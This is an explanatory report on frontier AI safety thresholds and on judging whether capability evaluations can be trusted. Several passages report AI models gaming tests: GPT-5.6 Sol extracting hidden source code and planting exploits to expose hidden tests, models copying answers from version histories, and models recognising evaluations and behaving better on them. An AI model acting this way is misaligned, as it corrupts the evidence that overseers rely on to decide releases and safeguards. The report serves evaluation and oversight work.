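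| AI research | High: like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Replaces all research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | Has substantially accelerated AI progress; separately, can automate any team working on AI capabilities |
| Misalignment | Research categories only | Systems that people rely on heavily, with wide access and some capacity for subterfuge, could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results | Tracked level: stealthy and aware enough of its situation that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control |

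Some of these differences would change whether a threshold counts as crossed. Automation that tripled a company's rate of progress would exceed the doubling in Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold speed in OpenAI's Critical threshold. The companies also use different baselines. Google DeepMind compares misuse with a world without generative AI, while Anthropic measures its threshold for new weapons against a world with the best models of 2023, so help that those models already gave doesn't count.

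Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on how the company uses a model as well as on what the model can do. The company could cross the threshold without training a new model, by giving an existing one more access and relying on it more. Testing the model alone would not detect this, so evaluators would also need a record of what the model is allowed to do inside the company.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

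Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more precise than most, but it is still hard to say what observation would show that a company had crossed it. A company can cross it either by replacing researchers with AI or by using AI to accelerate research.

Replacement means that the models could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. If those staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $8 billion would not meet the condition. If computing prices then halved, the same models would cost $4 billion and meet the condition, even though their abilities had not changed.

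The most direct test of whether models can replace a company's research staff would be to remove the staff and see whether progress continued, but a company is unlikely to try this. Evaluators could instead give models a whole team's project, from the choice of question to the result, and extrapolate to the whole staff. Google DeepMind's automation level is closer to this kind of trial, since it concerns the work of any one team at roughly comparable cost. But models that do 95% of the research have not replaced the staff, and the remaining 5% could be decisive. Its importance may be hard to judge while people are still doing it. Such models could also speed up research a great deal, so a threshold set at full replacement would be reached too late.

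The acceleration condition covers that case. It is met only if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to further acceleration.

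In Anthropic's example, training compute grows 3-fold in an ordinary year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which gives a 9-fold gain in "effective" scale. Because the gains multiply, two years of progress in one would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9). This standard is demanding because, if compute still grows only 3-fold, algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

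Even with good records, the evidence would arrive late. Suppose the doubling begins on 1 January, and evaluators can estimate effective scale only to within a factor of two. The new trend would take nearly four months to get that far ahead of the old one, and by then AI would have made seven and a half months of progress at the old pace. In practice it would probably take longer, since new models arrive at intervals and evaluators must also separate automation from other causes. OpenAI's lagging indicator is a fivefold speed-up that lasts several months. If "several" means three, the company would have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace before the condition was met. OpenAI also has a leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, but somebody would have to devise a test for that.

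The words "or expect" let Anthropic act sooner, and it has used them. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company declared the threshold met in a filing of 10 November 2026, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The previous day's system card for Mythos 5.2 had said, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet it. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

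A forecast can come in time to be useful, but outsiders will find it harder to check than a test score. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic had acknowledged in an earlier filing that it did not always recognise a significant acceleration at once and might miss one in future. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report, describes some outside evidence on the speed itself, a November finding by METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. That result is so close to the threshold that a modest measurement error could put the company on either side of it.

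### The dispute over persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as a risk, with its own thresholds. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would handle it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

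OpenAI gave two reasons. It believed that many of the problems call for society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI content. It also said that persuasion did not fit its criteria, and pointed to its definition of severe harm. It did not go through the five conditions one by one, but the difficulty is probably that manipulating an election need not kill anyone or cause a measurable economic loss, and its effects may build slowly.

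In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argued that no such response could cope with a model at the old Critical level, even with advance warning. He thought the old High level, roughly the skill of someone who can change a whole country, was also too dangerous to leave to others. In his view, a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were also divided over OpenAI's wider update to the framework. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to autonomous replication, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns.

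Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later and added a critical level for harmful manipulation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025). A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to result in severe harm. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory. It agrees with part of OpenAI's reasoning, since it expects these harms to unfold more slowly and thinks social defences could work. It treats these as reasons to avoid costly security measures, but still keeps the threshold.

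This seems the better use of the argument, because governments and platforms would benefit from knowing how persuasive a model is before its release, even if society has to supply most of the remedy. OpenAI's appeal to its criteria is also not clear-cut. AI self-improvement kills nobody directly either, but OpenAI tracks it because faster progress could outrun human oversight. The company can reply that runaway acceleration may be irreversible and that most manipulation is not, but that is a judgement about the two risks that the definition of severe harm doesn't settle.

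OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet new laws, does list harmful manipulation as a risk, though it sets no levels for it. The framework also gives OpenAI's stronger argument, which is that monitoring after release is often a better response than evaluation beforehand. A test of one conversation captures little of an influence campaign, which depends on accounts, audiences and repetition. But monitoring finds a campaign only once it has begun, and testing beforehand is possible, since Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on running covert influence campaigns. OpenAI and its critics would need to settle how much such a test predicts about a real campaign.

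### Where the steps break down

Sometimes no test matches a threshold. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity concerns many hardened, critical systems in the real world, and evaluators can't attack working power stations to see whether a model has reached it. They can build copies, but then have to argue about whether the copies are hardened enough and how many count as "many". Google DeepMind's level for weapons depends on "additional expected harm", which includes how likely people are to attempt an attack, and no model evaluation measures that. A sign of this problem is that nobody can say in advance which result would count as crossing the threshold. The developer then publishes some scores and a judgement, and readers can't see how the scores led to the judgement. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

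Developers can also drift towards tests that are easy to run. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but the company currently evaluates only AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess". Its better reason is that faster AI research could quickly bring on the other dangers. Even so, these evaluations could miss a model that greatly accelerated weapons research but did little for AI research. A reader can spot this failure by comparing what the threshold covers with what the tests cover.

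OpenAI's automated tests raise a similar concern. OpenAI wants tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and it plans to check them with occasional "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or work by outside experts. Its Safety Advisory Group can order a deep dive at any time, but if no automated test reaches its indicative score, the group may conclude without one that the model is below the threshold. If deep dives mostly follow high scores, OpenAI will learn when its automated tests exaggerate a danger but seldom when they miss one. It could guard against this by sometimes running a deep dive on a model with low scores.

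Finally, a developer may leave out a risk because it is hard to measure. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities into a research category partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. That secrecy makes the risk harder to assess but doesn't reduce it. OpenAI also cited physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, which do reduce it. A developer may be mistaking a risk that is hard to measure for a small one if its stated reason for leaving the risk out would no longer apply once a good test existed.

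Requiring a risk to be measurable has some merit, since a threshold that nobody can test may give false comfort. But Google DeepMind has found two ways to include risks that are hard to measure. It labels manipulation as exploratory, and it tracks a level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level if the company "cannot rule out" that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Poor tests therefore make a model more likely to reach the level, whereas under OpenAI's condition they make the risk less likely to be tracked at all. Harmless models will sometimes reach the level just because testing is weak, but the consequence is fairly light. Google DeepMind periodically assesses the remaining risk, and adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning only if it then judges them necessary.

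## Judging whether a test deserves trust

After a developer chooses a threshold and a measurable proxy for it, evaluators have to judge whether the proxy is good. They can check it against several metacriteria, such as whether it measures the right ability and marks answers correctly. They can't simply add up the proxy's ratings on these metacriteria, for the reasons Kuhn and Arrow gave, but they can investigate each one separately.

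The direction of a test's error matters as well as its size. When a developer wants to rule out a dangerous capability, a flaw that lowers scores is worse than one that raises them, because it can make a dangerous model look harmless. For a test of good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, a flaw that raises scores is worse. Many of the most detailed audits examine tests of coding and mathematics rather than weapons, but these audits still bear on safety because OpenAI uses coding results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework.

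### Measuring the right ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test's score is evidence of the ability the test is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be.

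One way to check a test is to compare how it and other tests rank the same models. Two tests of the same ability should rank models similarly, and more similarly than two tests of different abilities do. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ-accuracy, a benchmark for social bias, ranked them more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. Companies often report no other bias benchmark for a new model, so an improved score may mostly show that the model reasons better. A weak correlation between two tests means that one can't substitute for the other, but it doesn't show which is at fault, and both may measure legitimate versions of a vague concept.

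Evaluators can also check whether a single test measures one ability or several. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used results from 81 models to test whether its score reflects a general tendency to refuse. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them, allowing for the difficulty of each request. The best predictor with a single underlying ability gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 72%, and a predictor with three abilities reached about 77% (both are geometric means, converted from the paper's error measure). The three abilities were for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text.

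Of the 398 usable requests, 100 concern copyright and only 56 concern chemical or biological harm. A hypothetical model that refuses every copyright request and 60% of the others would score 70%, and so would one that refuses 20% of the copyright requests and 87% of the others. A developer worried about weapons should strongly prefer the second model. An overall score is therefore suspect when its parts don't rise and fall together, and the remedy is to report each part separately.

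### Marking answers correctly

A test also has to mark answers correctly. Experts can check this by reading a sample of passes and failures alongside the marking scheme. If strong models keep failing the same items, that is a warning sign.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems from open-source projects. For each one, the model gets a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that could not be inferred from the description. For example, one set of tests failed any fix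 without a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three bugs together, and the model had to fix all three to pass but received a description of only one.

About 82 of the 500 problems were therefore very hard or impossible to solve as described. A model that solved all the others would score 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which seemed to leave 19 points for improvement but may have left only three. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by having three experts independently review every problem when it created the set in 2024.

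That audit covered only problems that a strong model often failed, so it was likely to find flaws that lower scores and miss flaws that raise them. OpenAI looked for both kinds of flaw in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

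The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It could have passed them by submitting incomplete fixes, guessing what the tests required, or reproducing memorized answers. An evaluator could make this comparison for any test with a known error rate, and a score above the share of sound items is a reason to look more closely at the passes.

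Even mathematics problems with a single correct answer can contain errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the research organisation, which tracks AI progress, corrected 135 problems in its FrontierMath benchmark in June 2026 and removed 12 more. Together, these were 42% of the original 350 problems, all of which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post from a digital agency, reports that scores rose after the correction while the rankings stayed broadly the same. If so, the errors did little harm to comparisons between models. They would have done more harm to a rule that set a fixed score as the limit, because a model could have scored below the limit when its correct score was above it.

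### When the model cheats

A test is harder to score correctly when a model gets the right answer by breaking the test's rules. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests.

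METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a failure may underestimate the model, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equal to doing the work. Leaving the runs out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

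Evaluators usually have to read the record of what the model did to find this kind of problem. METR searches its runs with language models and keywords, and several people then review the suspicious ones. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives another reason to read the records. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code, though only the second is dangerous.

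### Repeatability and sample size

Evaluators can check repeatability by running the test again, but they should also ask how much the result would change with different tasks of the same kind. It is a bad sign if a developer reports one number without an uncertainty interval. Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

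METR's time horizons for the strongest models rest on few long tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take an expert eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR wrote that March that its confidence intervals are often a factor of two in each direction and that no task takes longer than 30 hours. Its estimate of 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore describes tasks nine times as long as any it had tested. METR gets such figures by fitting a curve, and the fit is very sensitive to results on very easy tasks.

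To measure a model's success rate more precisely, an evaluator mostly needs more tasks, because repeating the same ones helps less than one might expect. Suppose a model succeeds on half of 31 tasks with one attempt at each. The 95% interval for its true success rate on tasks of this kind is about 18 percentage points either way, or 32% to 68%. METR makes six attempts at each task, which would narrow the interval to about 7 points either way if all 186 results were independent, but they aren't. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its limit, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the model succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, six attempts narrow the interval only to about 15 points either way.

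### Headroom

Headroom is a test's remaining ability to separate stronger models from weaker ones. Evaluators can check it by comparing the best scores with the highest score a perfect model could get, which for SWE-bench Verified was nearer 84% than 100%. Headroom has run out when many different models have almost the same high score. Stewart and colleagues excluded three of the four refusal tests they considered because their average pass rates were between 92% and 94%.

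Frontier models can score at or near the maximum on several tests at once. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in September 2026, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench. It notes that these scores are at the limit of what the tests can measure. That FrontierMath tier has only 41 private problems, so one more correct answer would add 2.4 points.

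A saturated test can show that a model has reached a certain level but not how far beyond it the model has gone, so it can't rule out that the model has reached a higher threshold. If a test is so hard that every model scores close to zero, evaluators can't see when a model is getting closer to the threshold, and the first warning may come when one suddenly passes.

### Leaked answers

If a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data, a high score may come from memory. Evaluators can check by asking the model to recite them, or by comparing its scores on the test and on new questions of the same difficulty. A strong sign of memorization is that the model correctly answers problems that leave out information needed to solve them.

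OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company had judged almost impossible. One task required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies over 15 turns per problem, varying its approach. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than its ID. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much.

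A model can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. To prevent this, the evaluators would have had to remove those histories from the test environment, since keeping the test out of training data would not have stopped the copying.

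Leakage usually makes a model look more capable than it is. That could lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards, and it makes comparisons with earlier models unreliable. Leakage is more dangerous in a refusal test, because a model that has learned to refuse the requests in the test may still answer a slightly different one.

### Elicitation

Evaluators usually check elicitation by giving the model more attempts, better tools or more computing power and seeing whether the score stops rising. A low score that doesn't match what the model does elsewhere is one sign of weak elicitation.

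OpenAI saw such a mismatch with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

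OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but its explanation is plausible and outsiders can test it. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, the official harness would have hidden nearly two-thirds of the score that two ordinary settings could produce.

More elicitation can also produce misleading results if evaluators keep adjusting the set-up to suit the test. METR avoids this by using a small set of practice tasks to choose its tools and prompts, then running the model on a separate, larger set.

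### Testing what users will get

The tested model may also differ from the one the developer releases. Evaluators can compare written records of the model version, settings, tools and safeguards in the test and in the planned release. If either record is missing, or if the developer changed something after testing, the score may not apply to the product.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the different amounts of reasoning the testers allowed:

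| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. In the Standard harness, the score was still rising at the highest reasoning effort, so 62.7% may not have been the model's limit even there.

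Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies because every model works under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter is closer to what people get because OpenAI uses similar settings in its own products. Mixing the two is a mistake, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made it. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness, which looks like a nearly thirteenfold improvement, but the improvement was eightfold when both models ran in the same harness.

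How closely the tested model should match the release depends on what the test measures. For capability tests, evaluators often want a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic used one for its influence-campaign test, and OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one. But a test of whether the safeguards work needs exactly the version and settings that the developer plans to release.

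### Realism

A realistic test resembles the situation the developer is worried about. Developers can check this by comparing test results with results from that situation, or from tasks that are closer to it, such as longer and messier ones. A test is probably too artificial if models do well on it but fall short in similar real work. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

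METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes human experts who have little background knowledge of it, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new employee than for someone who knows the project. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. In January 2026, it also noted that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. A score from one field is therefore poor evidence about another, even when the method is the same.

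According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models increasingly identify certain tasks as evaluations and behave differently on them than on similar tasks in real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leaves open how reliably future systems will detect even well-designed tests.

Even a realistic test measures what a model does, not the harm that follows. As *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out, halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. Most of the harm might come from a few users who would find a way around the change.

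### Where the metacriteria conflict

Realism often conflicts with repeatable scoring. SWE-bench was attractive because its problems came from real software projects, but OpenAI thinks this is also why so many were broken. Programmers had written the descriptions for colleagues who could ask questions, and the tests to check one particular fix. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write problems specifically for testing models. These would be easier to score but could lose some of the confusion of real work.

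Another option is to keep the realistic tasks and have experts grade each response as a whole, as OpenAI does in its GDPval benchmark. This is expensive, and graders can disagree. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers' labels for what was wrong with a task overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. Some disagreement may be worth accepting in a test of laboratory work, where a technically correct answer may be useless to a novice, but probably not when tracking small changes between successive models.

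Secrecy protects a test from leakage but makes it harder for outsiders to check. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, so outsiders had little chance of finding the errors that affected 42% of the original set. The secrecy was also uneven, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Publishing every problem would not have guaranteed a thorough check either. SWE-bench Verified was public for a year and a half before OpenAI reported its flaws, and by then models had learned some of the answers.

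A reasonable compromise is to publish a sample of the test problems and let an independent auditor see the rest under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor should choose which problems to inspect, since the developer could otherwise offer its best ones. Questions about weapons may themselves be dangerous, which is a further reason to keep them secret and makes an auditor with access even more important.

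Thorough testing also takes time. METR's roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks because staff also have to set up the model, repair broken tasks and review suspected cheating. A short testing window will mostly cut into the time for that work.

Longer tasks need much more preparation. Suppose METR wanted 30 tasks that take an expert 100 hours each, with three experts attempting every task to establish the time. That would take 9,000 hours of skilled work, or about four and a half years for one person working full time. A company can hire many experts at once, but each attempt would still take about 100 hours, so it has to start building such tests well before it has a model that needs them.

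AI tools can do some of the work of auditing a test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the agents were a useful first filter but missed some of the problems that people found. Letting a model audit tests that its developer will use to judge it or its successors also carries some risk, which a human check of a random sample would help reduce.

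### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can begin with the decision that the score is meant to support. A test may be good enough to show that a new model is better than the last one and still be useless for ruling out a threshold. These questions should expose most of the serious problems:

1. Which result would change the release decision, and did the developer write that down before seeing the score?
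2. If the test is wrong, will the model look safer or more dangerous than it is?
3. Which other tests rank models in the same order, and does the score combine abilities that the developer should report separately?
4. Who has read a random sample of both passes and failures, and how many did they find wrongly marked?
5. What would a perfect model score, and how far below that is the new model?
6. How many different tasks are about as hard as the threshold, and how wide is the confidence interval there?
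7. Was the score still rising when the testers stopped adding effort?
8. Can the model recite the questions, or could it have found the answers during the test?
9. Which version, tools and settings did the testers use, and which will users have?
10. How did the testers count cheating, and what would the result be if they counted it differently?
11. What evidence connects success in the test to success in the real situation, and did the model show signs of recognising the test?

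If the developer can't answer one of these questions, the reviewer should work out how much worse the score could be. If that difference would reverse the decision, the developer needs to repair the test or find other evidence before relying on the result. Otherwise, the developer can address the gap later.

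## Reaching a finding when test results conflict

Test results can conflict even after reviewers have rejected the bad tests. A model may answer expert questions about viruses very well and still give novices no visible help in a laboratory. The developer has to turn these results into one finding on whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### Four ways to combine results

Suppose a developer has three tests for the same threshold, and each either raises an alarm or doesn't. Each test raises an alarm for 70% of models that have crossed the threshold and for 10% of models that haven't. If the tests make their mistakes independently, three simple rules have these error rates:

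| Rule | Wrongly finds a crossing | Misses a real crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Any alarm decides | 27.1% | 2.7% |
| Two of the three tests must alarm (a score with equal weights) | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| All three tests must alarm | 0.1% | 65.7% |

Letting any single alarm decide the finding makes sense when a miss could be catastrophic, but false alarms become more likely as the developer adds tests. With ten tests like these, 65% of harmless models would set off at least one. The rule therefore gives the developer a reason to run fewer tests or to explain an alarm away after seeing it.

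Requiring every test to alarm has the opposite problem, because a developer could make a finding less likely just by adding a test that rarely alarms. The rule is poor for three tests of the same ability, but it is reasonable if each test covers a step that an attacker can't skip, such as one of the five stages of building a biological weapon. A model that gives no help with one stage may not be enough for the attacker to succeed.

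A weighted score lets a good test count for more than a weak one. Epoch AI judged a virology test called VCT much more informative about real biological risk than two other benchmarks, LAB-Bench and WMDP. VCT covers tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people seldom write down, while WMDP covers textbook-style hazardous knowledge. With equal weights, the two weaker benchmarks could outweigh VCT. A score can also double-count nearly identical tests, or hide a serious result in one area behind good results in another.

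If the developer knows the tests' error rates, it can derive the weights from them. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the model has crossed the threshold, divided by its probability if the model hasn't. In the example, a reassuring result has a ratio of 0.3/0.9, or one third, and an alarm has a ratio of 0.7/0.1, or 7. The developer multiplies its odds before testing, called the prior odds, by the ratio for each result. Suppose the prior odds of a crossing are 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%), and one test gives an alarm and the other two give reassuring results. The new odds are 1/4 × 7 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.19 (a probability of 16%). Two of the rules in the table would clear this model, although the results have barely changed the estimate.

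Developers rarely know these error rates for catastrophic risks, so they mostly rely on an argued judgement about the evidence as a whole. Such a judgement can account for things a formula would miss, such as an alarm that came from a badly marked question or a low score that followed weak elicitation. But the people making it may want a particular answer, and others can't easily repeat their reasoning. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer can also ask someone to argue for the opposite finding.

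### When tests share a weakness

Start again from prior odds of 1 to 4, and suppose this time that all three tests reassure. If they are independent, the developer can multiply all three ratios:

1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/108, a probability of about 0.9%.

Now suppose the tests share one weakness, so that a model that gets past one gets past all of them. The three results then count as a single test:

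1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, a probability of about 7.7%.

If the developer accepts at most a 5% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, it can rule out a crossing only when the tests are independent. The scores are the same in both cases, so someone has to find out by other means whether the tests could fail together.

Most real sets of tests are somewhere in between. Suppose there is some chance that a dangerous model would look safe on all three tests for one shared reason, and that otherwise the tests work independently as before. The developer fails to meet its 5% limit once that chance exceeds about 13%. So a developer that can't show that a shared failure is fairly unlikely will not meet the limit, even if it doesn't think such a failure is likely.

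One weakness the tests may share is that the model recognises them. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals its Opus 4.6 model used to recognise evaluations, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions. The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look somewhat safer than it was. Anthropic also considered a more innocent explanation, that asking "is this a test?" is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would ask the same question with real users.

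Tests can also share a grader or the software that runs them. thezvi reports forecaster Peter Wildeford's objection that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models did much of the evaluation of Opus 4.6. Under time pressure, Anthropic used the model to debug the evaluation infrastructure. A blind spot common to Claude models could affect many of the results at once, though their involvement doesn't show that the results were wrong.

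Another test with the same weakness would leave the 7.7% unchanged. A test with the same likelihood ratio but without the weakness would lower it to 2.7%, so the developer should probably spend its remaining time on a different kind of evidence, such as a human trial or a review by outsiders with their own tools.

### Treating a threshold as reached when it cannot be ruled out

If the probability stays above its limit, a developer can treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold and apply the required safeguards. This precautionary finding shifts the burden of proof, because weak or conflicting tests now lead to more protection instead of less.

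Anthropic (2026) describes taking this precautionary route when its models had clearly approached a threshold but the company was unsure whether they had passed it. The approach also had a drawback the company hadn't expected. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other developers and governments to act, but a company that is unsure whether its models have crossed one has a weak case.

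Readers also learn less from the finding. A model with an 8% chance of having crossed the threshold and one with a 95% chance get the same safeguards, and both may appear in a system card as having "reached" it. The developer can avoid this by stating whether it believes the model has crossed the threshold or merely cannot rule it out.

Precaution is easiest when the safeguards are affordable. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, mainly against chemical and biological misuse, and found that it could apply them at reasonable cost. It doubts that this will hold at higher levels, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". If a precautionary finding called for security that no company can provide, the developer would have to stop or break its own rule. That would put it under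 great pressure to conclude that it could rule out its model having reached the threshold.

### The biology results

In biology, quick tests and slower trials support different conclusions. Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, because its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily. But passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either, because a model can know a lot of biology without being able to guide a beginner through practical work. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

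Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to get better evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the results for 153 novices randomly assigned to work with or without language models. On the main measure, 5.2% of those with a model succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

These percentages offer limited reassurance because they correspond to only about four successes among 77 people and five among 76. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the models runs from 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better, so the trial is compatible with models that do nothing and with models that double a novice's chance of success. An 80% chance of detecting such a doubling would have required about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

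The trial also used models from mid-2025, and Anthropic notes that more powerful ones are available by the time such studies finish. A result showing that a 2025 model gave little help is only weak evidence about a model released a year later, and the newer model passes the quick tests that evaluators can run on it.

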